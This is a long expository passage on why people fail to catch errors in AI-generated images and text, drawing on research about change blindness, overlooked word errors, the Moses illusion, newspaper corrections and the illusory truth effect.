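Kamali and colleagues' experiment used pictures from 2024 models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. Tan and colleagues tested newer models. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as a dented car or a cracked phone, and had six image models recreate each one from a written description. They then showed ten real and ten generated pictures to each of 136 people, who could not zoom in.

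| Image model | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

Participants distinguished Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures from real photographs slightly better than chance. They called 48.5% of the Gemini pictures synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs, which gives a poor but nonzero sensitivity (d′) of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues describe the results for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as no better than chance because a coin toss would give 50%. This description is slightly too pessimistic, since participants who could not tell the difference should have called only about 36% of the Gemini pictures synthetic, the same rate as for real photographs.

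Participants caught more fake receipts than fake photographs of damaged electronics because they were more suspicious of receipts in general. They missed 29% of the fake receipts and 43% of the fake electronics photographs, but they also rejected 51% of the real receipts, compared with 31% of the real electronics photographs. By my calculation, sensitivity was slightly lower for receipts (0.52, against 0.66 for electronics), so the lower miss rate doesn't show that fake receipts were easier to spot. The criterion (c) was −0.29 for receipts and 0.16 for electronics, where a lower value means a stronger tendency to judge an image fake.

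Training may also reduce false alarms, in which people judge real photographs to be fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 32 intelligence analysts judged 72% of pictures correctly before a brief course and 9 points more afterwards. Most of the gain came from real photographs. Accuracy on these rose by 14 points, though with so few analysts the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. A course that mainly reduces false alarms would be useful to a newspaper's picture desk, but would do little for someone who has to find the flaws in a picture they know an AI model made.

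### Noticing a difference between two versions

Reviewers can catch a change that looks normal only by comparing the altered version with the original, which people do badly. Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views or versions of the same thing. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark demonstrated it in 1997 with the flicker task, in which the experimenter alternates a picture with an altered copy and shows a brief blank screen between them. As Nightingale and colleagues explain, people often need many alternations to find the change. Without the blank, the altered spot would seem to jump and would attract the eye. The blank hides the jump by making the whole screen change at once.

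Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, measured how long people took to find a colour change. They showed 66 people up to 100 pairs of cartoon scenes in which one object changed colour. The two pictures alternated, each shown for 0.8 seconds with a 0.08-second blank in between. People knew there was exactly one difference and had a minute to find it. The typical search times for the pairs fell into two groups, one below and one above about 36 seconds, by which time the object had changed colour about 40 times.

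According to Nightingale and colleagues, people also miss changes without a blank screen, including across a cut in a film and between two pictures side by side, which is how a reviewer would probably compare them. Simons and Levin showed that change blindness also occurs in conversation. An experimenter stopped a passer-by to ask for directions, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind the door. Many passers-by went on giving directions without noticing the switch.

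People find this surprising because they expect to notice such things. Le Moan and Pedersen write that people greatly underestimate change blindness. People are similarly overconfident about single pictures. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, participants' average confidence rating was 5.2 out of 7, which on the researchers' scale means about 85% sure, but they were right 65% of the time. Answers given the highest confidence rating were more accurate, but 18% of them were still wrong. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that most people also believe they can spot AI-generated faces, although the best systems now make faces that are hard to detect.

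Applying these results to documents requires care. Suppose the clinic manager asks a model to shorten the summary of vaccination reminders, and the new version gives the cost of postal reminders as £40 instead of £400. The new sentence reads well, and it agrees with what the manager may remember, which is that some reminders went by post and that this cost money. Le Moan and Pedersen note that people detect changes to the gist of a scene more quickly than other changes. If the same is true of text, a changed figure in an otherwise faithful summary should be among the hardest changes to notice.

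In some ways the manager's task is harder than the flicker task. Nobody has told the manager that there is exactly one difference, and they may have read the original last week. A model that shortens a text also rewords most of it, so the wrong figure is one difference among dozens of harmless ones. In other ways the task is easier, because the text stays still, the manager can check one figure at a time, and software can mark the differences. The picture experiments are good evidence that people cannot rely on a change to draw their attention, but much weaker evidence of how many changes a methodical reader would miss.

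### Changes that nobody asked for

How much this matters depends on how often models change things without being asked. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much language models damage documents over a series of edits. They asked each model for a change and then for its reverse. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into files by expense type, then merges them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure errors without marking any edits by hand.

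The researchers wrote a program for each of 52 kinds of document to compare the content and ignore harmless differences. A score of 100 means the document came back intact. The score drops sharply if a model changes the butter in a recipe from 200 g to 800 g, but stays the same if it writes 0.2 kg for 200 g. The researchers tested 19 models over 20 edits in a row (ten changes and ten reversals), and counted a loss of at least 10 points in a single change and reversal as a critical failure.

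| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The models returned most documents almost perfectly for several rounds and then damaged them badly in one. These critical failures caused about 80% of the total loss, although the averages look like slow decay. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits has therefore learned little about the later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure within the first two edits in 6.5% of runs, and within twenty edits in 38%.

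Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into the content they kept. A reviewer may notice a missing section because the document is shorter, but a ledger with every entry present and a few wrong amounts looks complete. Better models may therefore leave fewer errors that are harder to notice.

These figures overstate the damage most users will see. The score counts mistakes in requested changes, such as an expense put under the wrong heading, as well as unrequested changes. Many tasks also required the model to reorganise a whole document, which models did less well than local edits. Longer documents also scored much lower. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) but only 60 on documents of about 10,000. AI companies have since released stronger models. GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months after the version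 of GPT-4o in the table, so current models probably do much less damage.

Code held up far better than prose, and 17 of the 19 models lost essentially nothing on Python programs. Images fared worst. In a small trial with nine image models, the best score was 63 after one change and its reversal, and 30 after 20 edits. The researchers scored images and text with different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the trial is a reason to check the whole of an edited photograph, not only the part the model was asked to change.

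Models also make unrequested changes when they update a document. *DocMEdit* (2025) classifies the errors models make when revising a document to match a list of new facts. Unsupported additions made up 78% of the errors. Another kind was an unexpected change of style. This is less serious because it doesn't alter the facts, but it gives reviewers more changes to read, which makes a false addition easier to overlook.

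Laban and colleagues ran a simulation without human readers, so they measured how much there is to notice but not how much people miss. Researchers could measure what people miss by extending the programs that the simulation uses to compare documents. These programs already break each document into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, before giving a single score. They could also list the parts that differ, which would provide the answer key for an experiment. Reviewers would receive the original, the request and the model's version, and half of the reviewers would see the differences marked. Marking should help most when the request is narrow. If the manager asked only for a shorter summary, a marked change from £400 to £40 would plainly be a mistake. If a treasurer asked the model to convert a ledger into euros, every amount would be marked, and the treasurer would still have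 to check the arithmetic to find the wrong ones.

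## Slips of wording and meaning that readers pass over

Readers often miss doubled words, missing words and claims that contradict common knowledge, though they can catch these errors without an original to compare. They miss errors even in words they have looked at directly.

In the 1960s Kenneth Goodman argued that skilled readers pick up a few cues and guess the rest, and that this is why someone can reread their own paper and miss the same misprints every time. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) explains why most researchers have abandoned this view. Eye-tracking studies show that skilled readers look directly at most words and slow down on rare ones. They tend to skip a predictable word only if they can see that it is there, just to the right of where they are looking. So they ought to notice when a word is missing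 or appears twice.

### Doubled, missing and swapped words

Staub, Dodge and Cohen, in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked 51 students' eye movements as they read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet." Other versions repeated the noun ("the swing swing"), left out "the", or contained no error. After each sentence, the students said whether anything was wrong with it. They reported errors in only 3% of the correct sentences.

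| Error | Noticed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled noun | 90% | 3.2 |
| Missing "the" | 67.5% | 2.3 |
| Doubled "the" | 46% | 1.8 |

The false alarm rate is the same for all three errors, so a general reluctance to object can't explain the differences. Huang and Staub describe an experiment by Healy and Zangara which suggests that the students overlooked the second "the", rather than seeing it and thinking it too trivial to mention. People reading such sentences aloud failed to read both copies of a doubled "the" more than 30% of the time, compared with less than 5% for a doubled "one", which is just as trivial a mistake.

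Readers often skip short words, and Staub and colleagues had expected this to explain why they miss a repeated "the", but it accounts for little more than a third of the misses. Students who looked directly at both copies still noticed the error only 66% of the time. If everyone had looked at both copies and noticed the error at that rate, the miss rate would have fallen from 54% to 34%.

Reading slowly is not enough to catch a doubled word either. In a small follow-up that Huang and Staub report, 17 children aged seven and eight read the same sentences slowly and skipped few words. They objected to 18% of the sentences with a doubled "the" and 17% of the correct ones, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart.

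Readers also overlook words in the wrong order. In *You That Read Wrong Again! A Transposed-Word Effect in Grammaticality Judgments*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) asked 57 people in a laboratory and 94 online to judge quickly whether strings of five French words were grammatical. Some strings were correct sentences with two words swapped, like "The white was cat big" in English. People accepted 12 to 16% of these, but only about 3% of strings like "The white was cat slowly", which are still ungrammatical when the swap is undone. People seem to miss the swap mainly when undoing it would give a correct sentence.

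### Inference, or several words at once

One explanation is that readers work out, very quickly and without realising it, what the writer probably meant. Gibson and colleagues, whose work Huang and Staub review, describe this as a calculation:

P(intended sentence | sentence seen) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(sentence seen | intended sentence)

Readers mentally correct a sentence when a slip could easily have produced it from another sentence that people are more likely to write. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", people often supply the missing "to". They rarely remove the "to" from "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers drop words more often than they insert them. People also corrected fewer odd sentences when the experiment contained many of them.

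Staub and colleagues apply the idea to the doubled "the". Readers often look directly at a "the" that they already recognised while looking at the previous word, so what seems to be a second "the" could be the first one processed twice. As an invented example, suppose that writers double one word in 10,000, and that eye movements create a false impression of doubling once in 1,000 times for "the" but once in 100,000 times for a longer noun. When a reader has the impression of a doubled "the", the chance that the page really contains one is about 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001), or 9%. For the noun it is 91%. A reader who goes with the likelier explanation will ignore the doubled "the" and object to the doubled noun.

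Mirault and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which readers recognise several words at once and keep only a rough record of their positions. If readers recognise "cat" before "was", they use their knowledge of grammar to place "cat" where a noun should go.

Showing the words one at a time tests this, because nobody can then process two together. When Liu and colleagues did so in Chinese, readers missed 11% of the swaps, compared with 3% of the errors in control sentences. When the whole sentence was visible, they missed 31% and 7%. *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing* (Huang and Staub, 2022) reports the same pattern in English, even when people could object as soon as they noticed a problem. People therefore probably did not notice the swap at first and then correct the sentence in memory. *The transposed-word effect under serial presentation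 revisited* (Wen and Grainger, 2025) also reports more errors on swapped words shown one at a time. Its meta-analysis of response times found a small effect under these conditions, weaker than with whole sentences. Grainger helped propose the parallel account, which makes this result harder to dismiss.

Atanasov, Liversedge and Degno (2025), in *Word order effects in sentence reading*, studied when swapped words begin to disrupt reading. If people recognise several words at once, they should sometimes slow down before their eyes reach the swapped pair. The 40 readers slowed down only after looking at the first swapped word.

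Inference explains more of the evidence than parallel processing does. Parallel processing may contribute, since people miss more swapped words when they can see the whole sentence. But it does not explain why people overlook a doubled "the" and notice a doubled noun, or how they overlook a missing word.

If readers perceived the error and then corrected it, we would expect their eyes to pause, but they don't. When people missed a doubled "the" or a swap, Huang and Staub could not distinguish their eye movements from normal reading. The same is nearly true of errors in grammatical agreement. Staub, Wolf and Dillon, in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, used sentences beginning "The editor of the magazines are reviewing". Readers accepted most of them, and when they did, they slowed down only very slightly, which the unexpectedness of the verb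 fully explained. Huang and Staub suggest that readers make the correction while fitting words into the sentence. On this account, a reader can briefly hold two recognised words before attaching either, then attach them in the order that makes sense.

A reviewer who misses an error like this gets no warning, because the sentence reads as smoothly as any other. Errors of meaning may be different. *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action* reports two eye-tracking experiments on words that meant the opposite of what the context required, such as "high" for "low". People who failed to detect the wrong word still looked back at it more often. So some reviewers may hesitate over a wrong word and move on without working out why.

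AI drafts are usually too fluent to contain many doubled or swapped words, so these experiments are useful mainly for what they show about how people read. Their results also don't apply to every missing word. Leaving out "the" usually breaks a sentence, but leaving out "not" often produces a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Without the source, that error is as hard to spot as the qualification dropped from the clinic summary.

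### Familiar text, and the error after the first

If readers fill in what they expect, they should miss more errors in text they know well. Goodman describes an author who reread a paper and missed the same misprints, which fits this prediction but is only an anecdote. Huang and Staub mention more systematic evidence from their other work, in which the frequency of the three-word phrase around a pair of swapped words helped predict how often readers overlooked the swap. Someone who wrote the prompt for an AI draft, or has already read two versions of it, also has strong expectations about what it says, but the swapped-word experiments don't test such readers directly.

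Finding one error can also make people less likely to find another. In an eye-tracking experiment on proofreading, people searched lists of words for typos, and those who had found one typo were more likely to miss a second. Radiologists have long called a similar problem "satisfaction of search." The first find may take up attention or memory needed for the rest of the search, or people may feel they have done their job and look less carefully. Participants searched faster after finding the first typo and spent less time looking at the second, which supports the latter explanation.

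The effect does not appear in every search. In the photograph experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, finding a specific target did not make people miss a broad one. Word lists also differ from prose, where a reader has to keep reading to follow the meaning.

An obvious typo may also draw attention away from a false statement. Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies, reported in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, in which some questions contained both an error of meaning and a typo or missing word. The typo or missing word distracted people from the error of meaning, and Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing a slip made people read more deeply.

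An AI draft without typos spares the reviewer a distraction, which should make false statements easier to catch. But Gibson and colleagues found that people mentally corrected odd sentences more readily when most of the surrounding sentences made sense, so reviewers may also give a clean draft more benefit of the doubt. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

### The Moses illusion

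When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer two, although they know that Noah built the ark. Erickson and Mattson reported this in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) collects the results of two decades of experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which used only four such questions, participants missed the wrong name 52% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements, the miss rate was 26.5%. Miss rates in later studies ranged from 9% to 44%.

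Much of the variation depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Three Dutch experiments in Büttner's table compared close and distant substitutes, one by van Oostendorp and de Mul, one by van Oostendorp and Kok, and one by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans.

| Experiment | Close substitute missed | Distant substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) | 29% | 16% |
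| Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) | 30% | 17% |
| The same, after learning to pair the wrong name with the topic | 44% | 32% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997), statements | 25% | 10% |

The third row is the best evidence here about familiarity. People who had just learned to associate the wrong name with other words from the sentence missed the error far more often, even when the name was a poor match. A reviewer who has seen the same mistake in an earlier draft may also miss it more often.

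Park and Reder explain the closeness effect by proposing that people first compare a question roughly with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if they find a mismatch. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, so "Moses" passes the rough comparison. "Nixon" does not, so people notice the error when asked about Nixon's ark.

Readers can miss a wrong name when it shares a surname with the right one. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), Shafto and MacKay asked questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. According to Büttner's table, people noticed 91% of the errors when the names were unrelated, 77% when they sounded similar, and only 51% when they were similar in both sound and meaning. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" is a perfect match for the moon landing, so the result may have little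 to do with sound. Whatever the mechanism, a report that attributes a decision to the wrong Dr Patel contains the same kind of error, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

The illusion also occurs when the error is visible on the page and readers need no knowledge of history or religion to detect it. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of a plane crash. In one experiment, 60% noticed that survivors don't need burying, but only 23% noticed a problem when the question said "the surviving dead", even though those two words contradict each other. In another experiment, between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial fits the idea of a plane crash, so people accept the word without asking whom it applies to.

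Warnings help readers catch more errors, but they still miss some. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people to judge whether questions were accurately phrased. Those told to put accuracy first missed 18% of the errors, while those told to balance accuracy and speed missed 33%. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit, people who knew they should object to distorted questions still missed about a third of the distortions. Memorising the relevant facts beforehand made their answers faster but did not reliably help them notice the wrong word.

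Drawing attention to the incorrect word has a larger effect. Brédart and Modolo (1988) found that people missed 9% of the wrong names when the sentence emphasised them, as in "It was Moses who...", and 34% when it emphasised something else. Underlining and capitals produced a similar gap, though Büttner suspects that people may simply have become more willing to object. Emphasis is hard to use in a real review because nobody knows in advance which word is wrong.

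Readers also catch more wrong terms after thinking about how the wrong term differs from the right one. When Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) preceded some questions with another that brought out such a difference, the miss rate fell from 42% to 30%. Expertise may help partly by bringing the relevant differences quickly to mind. Hannon and Daneman (2001) found that people who could retrieve their knowledge more efficiently were better at rejecting closely related substitutes. But people who know a field can still miss errors in it, and most of the physicians in the study by Kates and colleagues failed to flag a misplaced finding about a patient's pupils.

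### Missing an error and never having known the fact

The Moses illusion concerns people who know the right answer. Many of the researchers in Büttner's table therefore tested participants' knowledge to exclude anyone who believed Moses built the ark. Shafto and MacKay did not, so some of their participants may have missed the error because they did not know the right answer.

The difference is larger in the review of AI output, where reviewers often don't know the facts. Suppose a model names the wrong drug in a summary of a patient's history, and only 40% of reviewers know the right one. If those reviewers overlook the mistake 30% of the time, and the other 60% can't tell that anything is wrong, 72% of reviewers let the error through (60% + 0.4 × 30%). More careful reading could lower that figure by at most 12 percentage points. Reviewers could catch the remaining errors only by checking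 the medical record.

Many reviewers know a fact only roughly. A doctor may remember that the patient takes a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, without remembering which one. That is enough to question an antibiotic listed in its place, but not a different beta blocker. Someone who knows that the clinic started sending reminders "a few years before the pandemic" would object to 1989 but not to 2019. Substitutes that resemble the correct detail therefore get past both people who know the fact but check it roughly and people who know it only roughly. To tell these two groups apart, a researcher would have to ask reviewers afterwards what they knew.

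### Near neighbours in AI text

These results suggest that reviewers of AI drafts will miss a wrong but related detail, such as a drug of the same class, a neighbouring year or a colleague's name, more often than one that is out of place. If AI models mostly make errors of this kind, their errors will be harder to catch than careless slips.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) compared newspaper mistakes with false answers from language models. In 245 false answers from one set of questions, the models often replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. In a second set of 375 false answers involving numbers, most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Some kinds of mistake that were fairly common in the newspaper appeared in only one answer across both sets.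 These included numbers wrong by a factor of ten or more, wrong units, and Japanese characters that sound right but are the wrong ones.

This gives limited support to the argument from perception's assumption that AI errors are the kind readers expect. The answers came from tests of models' knowledge, and the errors in the second set were induced deliberately. A model drafting from a document may make other kinds of errors. Iwamoto and colleagues also did not ask readers how surprising the errors were.

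According to Büttner's table, Baker and Wagner (1987) planted false information in short explanatory paragraphs and asked people to underline it. People caught 80% of the false statements in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. A wrong detail mentioned in passing is apparently easier to miss than one that is the sentence's main point. In AI text, dates, job titles and names often appear in passing.

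Iwamoto and colleagues also planted errors, but tested language models instead of people. They replaced names, numbers, dates and other words in Nikkei articles and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to mark what was wrong, without letting it look anything up. It found 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. It did relatively well on errors of scale and units, which the researchers suggest often make a statement absurd, as when a record body weight of 635 kg becomes 635 g. The test can't show what human readers notice, but it suggests that an error close to the correct word or number is harder to detect from the text alone than a wild one, even for a system with wide general knowledge.

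### Errors that outlasted newspaper editors

Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted 234 corrections that Nikkei's morning and evening editions published between 2020 and 2023. Each corrected a mistake that professional editors had missed.

| Kind of error | Printed, with the correct version | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State, for Oregon State | 57 |
| Whole phrase | Imposed sanctions on Deloitte, for criticised KPMG | 30 |
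| Numerical value | ¥30 million, for ¥35 million | 29 |
| Date | June 2020, for June 2021 | 24 |
| Wrong character with the same sound | Two ways of writing the surname Honda | 23 |
| Word of similar meaning | Sales, for operating profit | 18 |
| Scale | 2 tons, for 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Word of opposite meaning | Youth employment, for youth unemployment | 14 |
| Unit or period | Per barrel, for per gallon | 11 |
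| Other word | Proposed, for expected to propose | 9 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st", for November 1st | 4 |

Of the 234 corrections, 142 (61%) involve names, values, dates, or words of similar or opposite meaning. Most of these errors are probably close to the right answer, although an error can fall into one of these categories without being close. Errors of scale and unit, which more often look absurd, account for only 26 corrections.

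This is what we would expect from the Moses experiments, but it is weak support for them because a list of published corrections gives no miss rates. Names may top the list simply because the people and companies named complain. The list includes only four grammatical errors, but that doesn't prove editors are good at catching them, since a newspaper has little reason to print a correction for a doubled word.

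GPT-5.4 did much worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 17% on 147 real mistakes involving a single word or number and 52% on the planted errors. Iwamoto and colleagues think real errors depend more on background knowledge and follow more complicated patterns. Selection probably also contributed, because the planted errors included easy ones that an editor would have removed before publication, while the printed mistakes had already got past people checking for them.

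## Why easy, detailed and confident text is believed

A reviewer may accept the wrong year in the clinic summary without opening the annual report, because nothing in the sentence made them doubt it. Research on belief helps explain why.

Psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they find easy to take in. They call the felt ease of reading or perceiving something processing fluency. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains how this ease leads to belief. When people weigh up a claim, they attend to its content and to how easy it feels to process. It may feel easy for a relevant reason, such as a coherent argument, or an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the type or earlier exposure to the claim. People notice the feeling more readily than its cause, so they take either kind of ease as a sign that the claim is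 right.

### Repeated claims, and people who know better

Repetition is the best-studied source of ease. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people rated the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they rated sets that mixed statements they had already seen with new ones. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true, a result known as the illusory truth effect.

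Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the record, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference. The effect is small for a single exposure, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that belief kept rising as people saw statements up to 27 times.

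The size of the effect depends heavily on what people are doing when they first meet a claim.

| Task at first reading | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 |
| An unrelated judgement, such as how interesting the statement is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 |

The last figure is not reliably different from zero, so a reviewer who asks whether each claim is true on first reading should be fairly safe from this effect. Someone who first reads a draft for style and checks the facts later should be more exposed. Ye and colleagues add that the protection gained by judging truth first seems to wear off after about two days. They also found no sign that the effect weakens when the claim is worded differently the second time, so a false claim that survives from one AI draft to the next may gain credibility even if the model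 rephrases it.

General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference. But when people learned that a particular statement was false or came from an unreliable source, they later rated it as less true than new statements.

Knowledge seems to protect people only partly from believing a statement because it feels easy. Fazio and colleagues (2015) had 39 people judge whether 176 statements were true, in an experiment that *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalyses. Half of the statements were common knowledge, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and half were obscure. Participants had already seen half of each kind. Fazio and colleagues then compared two accounts of how people reach a judgement. In the first, people search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the second, people sometimes accept a statement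 because it feels easy, without consulting what they know. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) explains both accounts in detail.

Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they rely on ease and accept the statement, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they do neither. The chance of accepting a false statement is then

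knowledge first: (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose, as an invented example, that K is 0.7, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Account | False statements flagged, new | False statements flagged, repeated | True statements flagged, new | True statements flagged, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 83.5% | 80.5% | 13.5% | 10.5% |
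| Ease first | 76.5% | 59.5% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

If people consult their knowledge first, repetition only makes them slightly less likely to object to any statement. If they go by ease first, they also become worse at telling false statements from true ones, because they stop using some of what they know. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second account. Schmidt and Heck's three new experiments also found that repetition made people worse at telling true from false, but they could not rule out the first account if people's knowledge differs between true and false statements. They also caution that F may include familiarity or recognition as well as ease. Under either account, expertise helps reviewers but doesn't guarantee that they will reject a familiar falsehood.

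### Colours and fonts

Repeating a statement changes more than how easy it is to read, so researchers have also tried to make statements easier to read without repeating them. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested 229 students on 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown in different colours on a white background. The students called statements in green, yellow or light blue true about as often as chance would predict, and called statements in the more visible blue and red true more often.

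Later results have been less consistent. Schmidt and Heck describe the evidence on contrast as mixed and the evidence on repetition as very robust. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to test a more specific version of the claim, that a statement gains credibility when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones.

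A related claim, that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully, has weaker support. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick arithmetic problems when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of problems solved. An organisation would therefore gain little by giving its reviewers AI drafts in a hard-to-read font.

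### When ease was a better guide

Relying on ease of processing to judge truth is often reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people tend to seek out sources they trust, so a statement they have encountered before is more likely to be true than a new one. True statements may also feel easier in themselves. In five experiments with 712 people, *Truth feels easy* found that people experience statements they know to be true as easier to process than ones they know to be false.

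People seem to learn from experience to associate ease with truth, and they can unlearn this. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood. This was harder to learn when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast.

Polished prose used to be some evidence that the writer was competent, because it required education and editing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea, from economics and biology, that a signal is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. People can now generate polished prose with a language model with almost no effort, whether or not the content is true.

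Invented figures can illustrate how overconfident readers could become by treating good writing as a sign of accuracy. Suppose that 70% of reports are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate reports are well written but only 30% of the inaccurate ones are. A reader of a well-written report can reasonably raise their confidence in it from 70% to 86%. Now suppose that a model writes all the reports, and that 98% of the accurate ones and 96% of the inaccurate ones are well written. Good writing now justifies raising confidence only to 70.4%. A reader who still raised their confidence to 86% would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

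Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers still trust polished text by asking 81 people to rate short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty", but matched the true ones in length and tone. When the summaries had no label, participants rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

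The experiment shows that lay readers can find fluent fabrications as credible as true text, but it does not show that fluency is the reason. Zhang and colleagues did not include a badly written version, and they excluded experts, so most participants had no way to spot an invented dynasty. The unlabelled true summary was always about quantum computing, while the unlabelled false ones were about silk or matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe in general, this difference could have hidden an ability to tell true from false.

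### Is AI prose easier to read?

Many explanations of why people trust AI text depend on the assumption that it is unusually easy to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The program predicted how long people would take to read 496 news articles and the same articles rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model.

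| Measure | Original article | AI rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds | −1.2% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds | +1.6% |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Surprisal (how unexpected each word is) | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

The rewrites took slightly less time to read overall because they were shorter, but readers spent slightly longer on each word. The model used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, but it put them where readers would expect them, which nearly made up for the delay.

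The difference of about 3.5 milliseconds per word is much smaller than the program's typical error of about 15 milliseconds per word for a single text. Random errors average out over hundreds of articles, but the program was trained on data from people reading ordinary published text, so its estimates for AI prose could be consistently too high or too low. The comparison was also with professional journalism, and AI text may have a larger advantage over a hurried email or a student's first draft.

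Reading time also differs from felt ease, which people are thought to use as a cue to truth. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the AI text more readable about 70% of the time. They tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. A reviewer who doesn't know where a text came from may therefore take its smoothness as a sign of a human author.

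Inexperienced writers may be especially likely to mistake smooth prose for good work. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The less experienced researchers made fewer definitive edits to the AI abstracts, apparently for this reason.

If a model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, reviewers can't use ease of reading to decide which to check. This is a problem even if AI prose is no easier to read than human prose.

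### The errors people remember noticing

Users may have the wrong idea of what an AI error looks like. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had come across hallucinations. Of that group, 58% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by their poor quality.

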